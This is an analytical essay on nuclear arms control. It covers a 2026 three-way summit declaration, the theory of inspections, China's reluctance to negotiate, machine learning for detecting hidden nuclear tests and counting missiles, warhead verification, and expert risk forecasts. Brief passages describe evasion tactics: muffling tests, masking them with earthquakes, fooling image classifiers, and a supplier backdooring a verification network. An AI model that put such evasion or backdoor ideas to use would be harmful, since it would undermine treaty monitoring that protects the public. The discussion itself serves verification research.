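Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, the first time the leaders of all three countries had met. Their declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders state that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration sets no limits on arsenals and lists no steps for managing the risks, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Reuters reported that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals.

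Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985. All five recognised nuclear states repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so another repetition is weak evidence of how they will behave.

Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", which is China's usual position. But he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. He may have been signalling flexibility or just being polite as the host. Trump's account of private exchanges suggests that little has changed. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three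 times as many as China has.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested some modest measures of success, including senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk, commitments to fail-safe reviews, and talks on advance notice of American and Chinese missile tests. The declaration contains none of these. The Initiative also said a commitment to dialogue would be significant if the leaders gave clear directives to begin, but the declaration sets no start date.

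Recent nuclear dialogues have been short. China dropped nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its stability dialogue with Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither dispute had been settled when the three leaders met.

### What inspectors give away

An arms race costs both sides money that a treaty could save, yet treaties are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is often the military information that inspections would reveal. Letting inspectors in could remove the fear of cheating, but inspections thorough enough to assure one side may also show it how to attack the other.

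In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches and can respond by arming or going to war. If the watching state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons before the other side can react, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the value the deal saves, which the cheater could lose. $G$ is the gain from success, and $k$ is the cost of trying. This version leaves out the model's discount on future gains.

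If $G$ is 100, $S$ is 20 and $k$ is 2, satellites need to detect a third of secret efforts for the deal to hold when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 87.5 percent when $\lambda$ is 0.2. Satellites that detect half would be enough in the first case, but the second would require inspectors. AI that sped up weapons production, as Pimpale expects, would raise $\lambda$ and so increase the need for inspections. When inspections are needed, a deal is possible only if some level of access detects enough secret efforts and is also safe for the state that admits the inspectors.

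Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three different settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces could have helped the United States overthrow him. During the Cold War, an attempted freeze failed in 1964, while SALT I succeeded after satellites made it possible to count silos.

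INF missiles were on mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspections. The United States first demanded access "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept this on its own territory. Negotiators settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at one production plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Better sensors could make some future treaties possible without inspections, as they did for SALT I. They are less helpful for weapons that survive by hiding, because a satellite network that can count every mobile launcher can also help target them. AI probably makes this problem worse. If software can narrow a search using roads, fuel depots and past movements, even small details an inspector learns at a base become more useful to an attacker.

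The theory is better at explaining which treaties governments sign than why those treaties end. The United States and Russia had inspected each other's bases for years under New START, so both governments had found a level of access they could tolerate. But Russia suspended the treaty anyway, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider critical, and complains that Washington tends to honour agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty's end supports this complaint if the American account of Russian cheating is right. New START fits the institute's argument poorly, because it limited the core of Russia's arsenal and American agencies found Russia close to the limits even after inspections had ended.

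### Why China has stayed out

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American officials wrongly expect China to approach arms control as the Soviet Union did. The two superpowers feared a surprise attack from each other, so both benefited from hotlines and launch notices. China was much weaker than either. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) describes American nuclear threats against China during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and Soviet threats in 1969.

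Chinese leaders concluded from the history of nuclear test bans, Wu explains, that stronger powers use arms control to hold China back. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a partial test ban before China had built a bomb. By the time China signed a complete ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States had carried out 1,050. Because of this distrust, China has put the ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others, and it keeps its arsenal secret partly to protect that ability.

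Wu wants China to change its approach now that its forces are larger, and thinks it would be more likely to do so if Washington showed restraint and accepted that each country is vulnerable to the other. Rust (2025), in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, is also hopeful that a more confident China would discuss risk reduction. China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, but sustained talks did not follow. Wu can reply that American counterforce weapons and Golden Dome have kept China from feeling secure. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory does not specify how secure China would have to feel.

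Even a secure arsenal might not be enough to bring China into nuclear talks. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, finds that Chinese officials are saying more clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they address nuclear issues.

### Arsenals with and without treaties

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and the abandoned INF and Open Skies treaties with stabilising competition between East and West. Warhead counts are weak evidence for this, because arsenals have grown and shrunk both with and without treaties.

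| | Arsenals grew | Arsenals shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or informal limits | The combined US and Soviet stockpile, 1972 to 1986 | The United States and Russia since 1987 |
| No limits | China since 2015 | Britain and France in the decades after the Cold War |

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both superpowers put several warheads on each missile. The large cuts came later, at about the same time as the INF Treaty, START and the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev's rise to power made both the treaties and the cuts more likely, so the cuts might have happened without the treaties. More generally, leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Governments also tend to sign limits that they already find acceptable or even advantageous. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control*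 (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought several goals at once in the ABM Treaty, and includes military advantage among the main purposes of arms control.

The years after relations soured provide better evidence that treaties have an effect of their own. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, yet both it and the United States met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia apparently stayed close to them even after it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Perhaps neither country wanted more warheads anyway, but both had planned their new missiles and submarines expecting the other to stay within the limits, and the treaty gave them good reason to expect that.

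The effect on transparency is much clearer, because inspections and data exchanges existed only under the treaties. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen and commanders ask for more weapons. Suppose analysts think a rival has 1,550 deployed warheads, give or take 20. A cautious planner would prepare for 1,570. If the margin grew to 200, the planner would prepare for 1,750, even though the rival had added none. The rival's planners, facing the same uncertainty, would do the same.

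The end of New START also ended the promise the United States and Russia made in it not to interfere with each other's satellites. If a warning satellite fails now, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack.

### Whether AI talks can carry nuclear agreements

Perry World House suggests that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on international concern about AI. It concedes that AI changes quickly, that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new, and that private companies are heavily involved. But it also notes that these companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing a secret weapons programme. That would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

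Wu's account suggests another advantage of talks about AI. China has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, but its AI models are only months behind. It would therefore be in a stronger position than in nuclear talks, and might be less inclined to see the negotiations as a trap.

The best evidence for this approach comes from 2024. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States that year, but in November Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cooperation on AI therefore continued despite a dispute that had stopped the nuclear talks. However, the affirmation did not require either government to give anything up, since each already preferred that policy.

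Sceptics expect political disputes to stop AI talks too. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and that today they do not seem to be. Ryabkov has rejected "compartmentalization", his term for talks on the issues that interest Washington while it ignores those that matter to Moscow. Separate talks on AI and nuclear weapons could easily meet the same objection. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at Shenzhen, so the leaders there could have linked the two subjects, but the three-way declaration does not mention AI.

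Limits on AI itself would be especially difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that governments do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology. In this respect AI is more like 1920s aircraft than 1920s battleships, because the same models and data centres can serve companies and armies.

The record therefore supports using AI talks for measures that require no inspections, such as promises of human control, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and fail-safe reviews. Governments give up little by adopting such measures, and the 2024 affirmation shows that they can sometimes agree on them even when they will not discuss warheads. There is much less reason to expect AI talks to lead to limits on nuclear arsenals. China would probably accept a cap only if it believed that its weapons could survive an American first strike, and American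 progress in AI gives China more reason to doubt that they could.

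## Tests of machine learning for verifying arms control and test bans

American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's missile bases since 2020, so governments depend more on remote sensors to detect treaty violations. These sensors record far more data than analysts can examine, and machine learning (software that learns from labelled examples) could do much of the sorting. Researchers have tested it extensively for monitoring nuclear test bans, because earthquakes and quarry blasts provide plenty of training data.

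### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. But according to CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, 307 of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are already working.

Seismic stations record waves in the ground and provide most of the evidence on underground explosions. Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only radionuclides can show that an explosion was nuclear, but the wind may take days to carry them to a station, and a well-sealed test may release too little to detect. Analysts therefore combine seismic data, which give a time and place, with wind models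 that show whether radioactive gas detected later could have come from there.

Software at the organisation's data centre groups signals that might share a source into candidate events, but many of these are false. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, found that experts had rejected more than 58 percent of the automatic events in their data. One reason is that the software uses data only from the stations that detected something. If three distant stations detect a signal and a closer one records nothing, an analyst will suspect that the software has combined unrelated signals. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that makes the same check. A physical model predicts which stations should have detected the event, and the classifier uses a few scores that measure how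 well the records fit that prediction.

The software also misses real events. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov 2026) describes a method that compares new signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. The method can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten, and in past experiments it added 50 to 70 percent more events to the organisation's reviewed list.

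### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion pushes outward in all directions, which produces mainly P waves, the compression waves that arrive first. In an earthquake, rock slips sideways along a fault and produces stronger S waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists have long used the ratio of P to S waves to tell explosions from earthquakes.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, tested whether a neural network could do better than the wave ratio. They used recordings of earthquakes and 90 buried chemical explosions in four parts of the United States. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random explosion as more explosion-like than a random earthquake. The wave ratio alone scored 0.87 and the network scored 0.99. But the network did much worse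 on a region left out of its training, while the ratio did only slightly worse. A model that combined the two did best in new regions.

The score of 0.99 is probably too high. The researchers turned the 90 explosions into about 178,000 training and test examples by using many stations and shifting the start times. They then split the examples at random, so recordings of one explosion could appear in both sets.

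Performance in new regions matters most for a treaty, since a cheater may choose a site where nobody has tested before. But a model can also fail in a region it was trained on. *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025) describes a network for a Czech mining area that almost never confused quarry blasts with natural earthquakes in records from 1992 to 2002. The same network failed on modern records until the researchers trained it on both sets. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) found that extra training examples made a model better at recognising surface events such as landslides but worse at recognising nearby explosions.

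Few recordings of nuclear tests exist, and many come from the same few sites. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, therefore used different test sites for training and evaluation. Accuracy was about 90 percent, which is a better guide to performance at a new site than the 0.99.

The best published result comes from a statistical method that distinguishes explosions from earthquakes by estimating the forces at the source of the seismic waves. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* reports that the method correctly classified 99 percent of 140 known American explosions, compared with 82 percent for earlier methods. It also correctly classified all six North Korean nuclear tests and 98 percent of earthquakes. But it needs clear recordings from several stations, which a very small explosion may not produce.

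### Small, muffled and masked explosions

The monitoring network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. It can identify much smaller ones at known test sites, where analysts can compare new signals with recordings of earlier tests. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that analysts could use such comparisons to detect an underground explosion of a few tonnes or less.

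A cheater can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, where much of the energy compresses and heats the air instead of shaking the rock. This effect, called decoupling, cut the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70 in the strongest case on record, which was in a salt dome. In a 2012 report, the US National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-tonne test in hard rock would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes, which a network might detect at a known site but could easily fail to identify.

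Muffling a test creates other evidence. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Digging it would involve removing about 33,500 cubic metres of rock, which might be visible in satellite images. Radioactive gas can also seep out through cracks.

A cheater could also wait for an earthquake to mask a test. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) describes how researchers at Los Alamos scaled down recordings of Nevada explosions and inserted them into recordings of earthquakes. A detector found a 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time, but only 37 percent of the time when an earthquake had occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of it. The cheater would have to keep a device ready and fire it almost immediately after an earthquake,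 which would be easier during a long series of aftershocks.

According to the National Academies, even nuclear tests below 100 tons could help a state check weapon safety and develop simple low-yield devices, and tests of up to 1,000 tons could help it improve implosion designs.

The United States is trying to get better at detecting muffled nuclear tests. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the country set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September for this purpose. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the blast imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test. Such experiments could also supply training examples that the machine learning models lack.

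### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025.

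The treaty organisation first responded that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, and that later analysis had not changed this, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nor, China's main test site, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He added that the signals were "not typical of mining explosions", Newsday reports.

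The same day, CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small events in the area, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and CTBTO could not determine their cause from this data alone. This does not contradict its first response, because detecting a signal does not identify it as a nuclear test. But two events are harder to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion. Their published coordinates are about 59 kilometres apart, although such weak signals are hard to locate.

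The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found the signal. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as in an explosion, but earthquakes can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Kitov reprocessed three days of data from the region and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at hours that suggest mining or other industry, and Kitov did not identify any as the alleged test. The software had produced these events automatically, and analysts had not reviewed them.

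A larger event near Lop Nor, of magnitude 4.8, was much easier to assess. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that it resembled past earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. An event two units of magnitude larger produces roughly a hundred times more ground motion, so many more stations can record a clear signal.

AI may have contributed to the American case. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) speculates that better algorithms are one reason the 2020 event attracted attention again. Washington may also have secret intelligence. The public data are compatible with a small explosion, but they do not establish that one occurred, let alone that it was nuclear. A better classifier would still be limited by the same weak recordings.

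Closer seismic stations would help, but Yeaw said China had refused to allow them as near to Lop Nor as the United States allows them near its Nevada site. Inspectors could help more, and Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025) quotes the treaty organisation as saying that final confirmation must come from what they find on the ground. The organisation scheduled a six-week practice inspection in Namibia for October and November 2026, after earlier ones in Kazakhstan and Jordan.

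The organisation cannot inspect a real site until the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 states on its executive council would have to approve, and the inspection area could be no more than 50 kilometres across, too small to include both reported locations. Delay also reduces the evidence inspectors can find. Argon-37, one of the gases they look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so none would be left from a test in 2020.

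### Forty false flags for one test

An illustrative example shows why a learned model cannot replace these steps. Suppose stations record 40,000 seismic events in a year, and one is a nuclear test. The software detects 99 percent of tests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other events. It will produce about 40 false flags, so the chance that any given flag is right is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 40} \approx 2\%$$

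As with missile warnings, most flags from even an accurate detector are false when it is looking for something very rare. The share that are false depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate and on how many events it examines.

| Events examined in a year, including one test | False-flag rate | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 worldwide | 0.1% | 40 | 2% |
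| 40,000 worldwide | 2% | 800 | 0.1% |
| 40,000 worldwide | 10% | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 220 around Lop Nor | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 3,650 around Lop Nor | 0.1% | 3.7 | 21% |

The rates of 2 and 10 percent are close to the error rates of the statistical method and of Barama and Kong's model. The last two rows use Kitov's figures. The organisation lists about 220 events a year in a large area around Lop Nor. A rate of 30 events in three days would come to about 3,650 a year. Lowering the detection threshold can therefore reveal smaller tests, but it makes each flag less reliable.

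Cutting 40,000 events to about 41 would save analysts a great deal of work, and they could then check the remaining events for other kinds of evidence, such as drilling in satellite images. If such evidence supported 90 percent of correct flags and only 1 percent of false ones, a supported flag would be correct about 69 percent of the time. That might justify requesting an inspection, but a government would still have to decide whether it justified an accusation.

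Developers and diplomats may want different error rates. The Lawrence Livermore poster *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning* describes false positives as "mere annoyances" and missed explosions as unacceptable, and concludes that its model is not accurate enough to handle millions of recordings a day. Tolerating false positives makes sense for a first screening, where an analyst can discard them. But if governments made accusations based directly on the model's output, false positives would damage the treaty.

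### Counting missiles from orbit

Satellites can help verify limits on missiles because large military sites are hard to hide. Building a silo takes months of digging and leaves roads, fences and spoil heaps. Bombers often park in the open, but mobile launchers are harder to count because they spend much of their time in garages.

A neural network trained on labelled images can search a large area and pass likely matches to an analyst. In a 2017 trial, researchers at the University of Missouri searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Using the network cut the search time from about 60 hours to 42 minutes, and the search was about as accurate as one by people alone, at roughly 90 percent. But such sites have a distinctive layout, and the trial did not test whether the network could find launchers that someone was trying to hide.

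*Inspections Without Inspectors*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists paper by Igor Morić and Matt Korda, proposes a treaty that relies on satellites instead of on-site inspections. The proposal builds on SALT II, which each side verified mostly with its own satellites and other intelligence. Under the proposal's "Cooperative Technical Means", governments could use national or commercial satellites to count silos, mobile launchers and submarine missile launchers, and to track heavy bombers.

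Cooperation can make mobile launchers easier to count. START let each side ask the other to display them in the open for satellites to photograph. This also eases the conflict between verification and survival, because a display shows how many launchers a base has but not where they will be the next day. A state that cheated would have to keep its extra launchers elsewhere, with their own crews and maintenance, and AI could look for unexplained activity at those sites.

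Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. About half of America's land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and loading them would require no new silos. Images might show crews opening silos, but the crews could be doing routine maintenance. Limits on launchers are therefore much easier to verify by satellite than limits on warheads.

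States could start without a treaty. *Demonstrative Verification* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests that a government make a public commitment and then let others check it with commercial satellites. This avoids long negotiations, but the government chooses what to show.

### Matching warheads without revealing them

To verify a limit on warheads, inspectors must confirm that an object is a real warhead, for example before its owner dismantles it. A detector can measure the neutrons and gamma rays that plutonium and uranium emit, but detailed measurements could reveal the weapon's design. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop in Vienna where 25 people from nuclear and non-nuclear states practised negotiating the balance between confidence in verification and the intrusiveness of inspections.

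One approach is to compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might choose that warhead at random from missiles on duty, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies. An information barrier, a sealed device between the detector and the inspector, then shows only a green light for a match or a red one for a mismatch. The owner must be sure that the device leaks no other information, and the inspector must be sure that it isn't rigged to show green.

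Zero-knowledge methods avoid having to hide a secret measurement inside a computer. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one that works as follows:

1. A neutron source shines through the warhead onto a grid of detectors. Suppose one detector would count 300 neutrons behind a genuine warhead.
2. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, and loads the others so that each should also end at 1,000.
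3. If the warhead matches the reference, the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If someone has replaced its core, some counts will be too high or too low.

An owner with a fake could try to load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the reference and which on the object under test. A false set then has a 50% chance of being used on the wrong object in each round. The chance of fooling the inspector in all $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds.

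Princeton researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 using steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. Their test showed that the comparison can work, but not how often it would make mistakes with real weapons in a military facility.

Machine learning could speed up template checks somewhat by recognising a match from fewer neutrons, but it is otherwise poorly suited to them. Warhead owners will not share the measurements needed to train a network, and one trained on simulations could fail on real weapons, as the seismic models did on new regions. A network trained on secret measurements might also retain details of them. A network's supplier could train it to report a match whenever it detected a particular harmless material. A simple statistical comparison is easier for both sides to check.

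### Software that rivals can trust

Governments are more likely to accept a verification model if they can test it on shared data. The treaty organisation already gives its members access to its recordings, so China and the United States can both reanalyse the 2020 signals. They could also test a model jointly, with each side supplying recordings of explosions and earthquakes that the developers had never seen. This would be a better test than using a random sample of data the developers already had.

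Joint work also depends on scientists being able to cooperate safely. Valerio and McCarthy (2026) report in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* that China has held the American seismologist Youlin Chen since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and a US senator. Still, Arms Control Today reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss the testing allegations.

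People also need to be able to dispute the reasons for a model's classification. Cohen and colleagues' classifier can show that an event is doubtful because a particular station should have detected it but did not, and another government can check whether that station was working. Kong and colleagues mapped which parts of a recording most influenced their network and found that it relied mainly on the P and S waves, as a seismologist would. This finding makes the network more credible but does not explain why it classified a particular event as an explosion.

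Cheaters may also manipulate the data the model receives. The monitoring stations sign their data digitally, which makes it hard to alter recordings on the way to Vienna. But signatures don't protect against a cheater who changes what the sensors observe, perhaps by surrounding a test with chemical blasts timed to look like mining, or by painting a launcher's roof with a pattern that confuses an image classifier.

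Sharing the model makes it easier to disguise a test because a cheater can practise on its own copy. Suppose the model misses 1 percent of disguised tests, and the cheater tries 100 different disguises in simulation. If the results are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that the model misses at least one. Real rock may not behave like the simulation, so the cheater would still take a risk. Governments could increase that risk by using a simple shared model for official reports and keeping their other models secret.

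## Forecasts, and which measures keep their value across AI futures

A better method for detecting hidden nuclear tests is useful only if a test ban still matters when the method is ready. The value of other work on nuclear risk likewise depends on how long nuclear war will remain possible and how likely it is in that time. Nobody can measure either, so researchers have asked panels of people to estimate the odds.

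### The odds of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The largest such panel had 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments. It answered two long surveys in 2024 for the Forecasting Research Institute (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The researchers asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster said 1 percent. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10 percent.

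Spread evenly over about 21 years, the experts' 5 percent comes to roughly 0.24 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 percent.

Participants also estimated that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the risk. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would more than double the risk. But the median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. That is surprising, given how much of the debate about AI and deterrence concerns finding submarines. Perhaps participants reasoned that submarines could become easier to detect and still be far too hard to track.

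Forecasters disagree about whether a nuclear war is more likely to start by mistake or by choice. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, professional forecasters working with Metaculus, an online prediction platform, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 percent. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause of escalation. The superforecasters of 2024 thought a deliberate detonation by 2030 was five times as likely as one based on a mistaken belief that an attack had begun, while the experts considered the mistaken detonation slightly more likely. The disagreement matters for policy because better safeguards against error do little to stop a leader who has decided to attack.

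### Six policies and their chances

Williams and colleagues then asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the risk. Participants had to count only the effect of the policy itself, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between the governments. They also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit campaigning for it. The table gives the median estimates.

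| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Same, with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Fail-safe reviews by all nuclear states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Joint risk assessment of AI in NC3, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| All nuclear states ratify the test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 10% |
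| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Treaty ending production of plutonium and uranium for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 6.5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would combine to a cut of about 65 percent. They expected only 50 percent, which suggests they thought the policies would prevent some of the same wars.

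Both groups favoured the communications network most. It would let leaders talk in pairs or all together over encrypted links that could survive physical damage and cyberattack. Supporters pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when slow and uncertain messages made a settlement harder. Sceptics replied that some governments have left existing hotlines unused, that a government could use the network to spread false information, and that talking does not remove the cause of a dispute.

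Supporters of fail-safe reviews thought the reviews could prevent accidents and improve how leaders decide in a crisis. Sceptics thought accidents contribute little to the total risk, governments already review their own systems, and North Korea and Israel were unlikely to take part.

The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarizes a later seminar on the same data, notes that participants gave less weight to some widely debated ideas, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Eight percent of experts thought ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it could slow a response and weaken deterrence.

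Fewer people assessed policies for particular rivalries. Twenty-five experts considered a successor to New START, and their median estimate was that it would cut the risk by 20 percent, the same as for fail-safe reviews. Only ten considered regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China, too few for the exact figures to mean much. They expected the talks to cut the risk by 25 percent and gave them a 45 percent chance of happening. They made these forecasts well before the Shenzhen summit produced a promise of three-way dialogue.

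### Twenty orders of magnitude

A newer study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), casts doubt on all such numbers. In its workshops, 36 experts and skilled forecasters considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began in 2029 with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further steps: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state.

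In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates for the last step differed by 20 orders of magnitude. One participant's figures implied about a 9 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the United States, while another's implied about 1 in 10^21. Expertise made no difference to the estimates, whereas in the 2024 surveys the experts' median was five times the superforecasters'.

It is hard to tell who is right because there are almost no past cases against which to test forecasts of nuclear war. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that is only weak evidence against the estimate, which implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

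The 2024 panel also had few members from Russia, China or the Koreas, and few from governments or armed forces. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint. Apart from a larger role for low-yield weapons in the American and Russian arsenals, the list contained little that would test the view that stronger arsenals would prevent war. Participants finished the surveys in August 2024, before New START expired and before the last two years of progress in AI.

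Survey results can also sound more alarming than they are. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* reports that 40 percent of the strategists and foresight experts surveyed in late 2025 expected another world war within about ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one, and a world war could occur without nuclear weapons killing 10 million people.

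Panels may be better at comparing measures than at estimating total risk. Two people whose estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war differ by a factor of a thousand can still agree that a hotline would help more than a test ban. In the Carnegie workshops, the ranking of which steps were most important to prevent was fairly consistent across the three rivalries. Preventing the last steps, after someone had used a nuclear weapon, would in theory help most, but participants struggled to name practical ways to do it.

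Preventing early nuclear alerts looked more feasible. The participants' figures implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Governments have neglected this early stage of a crisis, which is fairly well understood because real alerts have happened several times.

### Three futures for eight measures

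*Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Nelson and Kvaratskhelia, 2026), from the think tank New America, offers a way to choose measures when the future is uncertain. It assesses the SLCM-N, a planned American nuclear cruise missile that attack submarines would carry. Because the missile is unlikely to enter service before the mid-2030s, the paper examines how it would perform in four versions of that decade, which differ in the pace of technological change and in how other countries view American nuclear policy. A measure that helps in most of the futures is a safer choice than one that helps only in a particular future.

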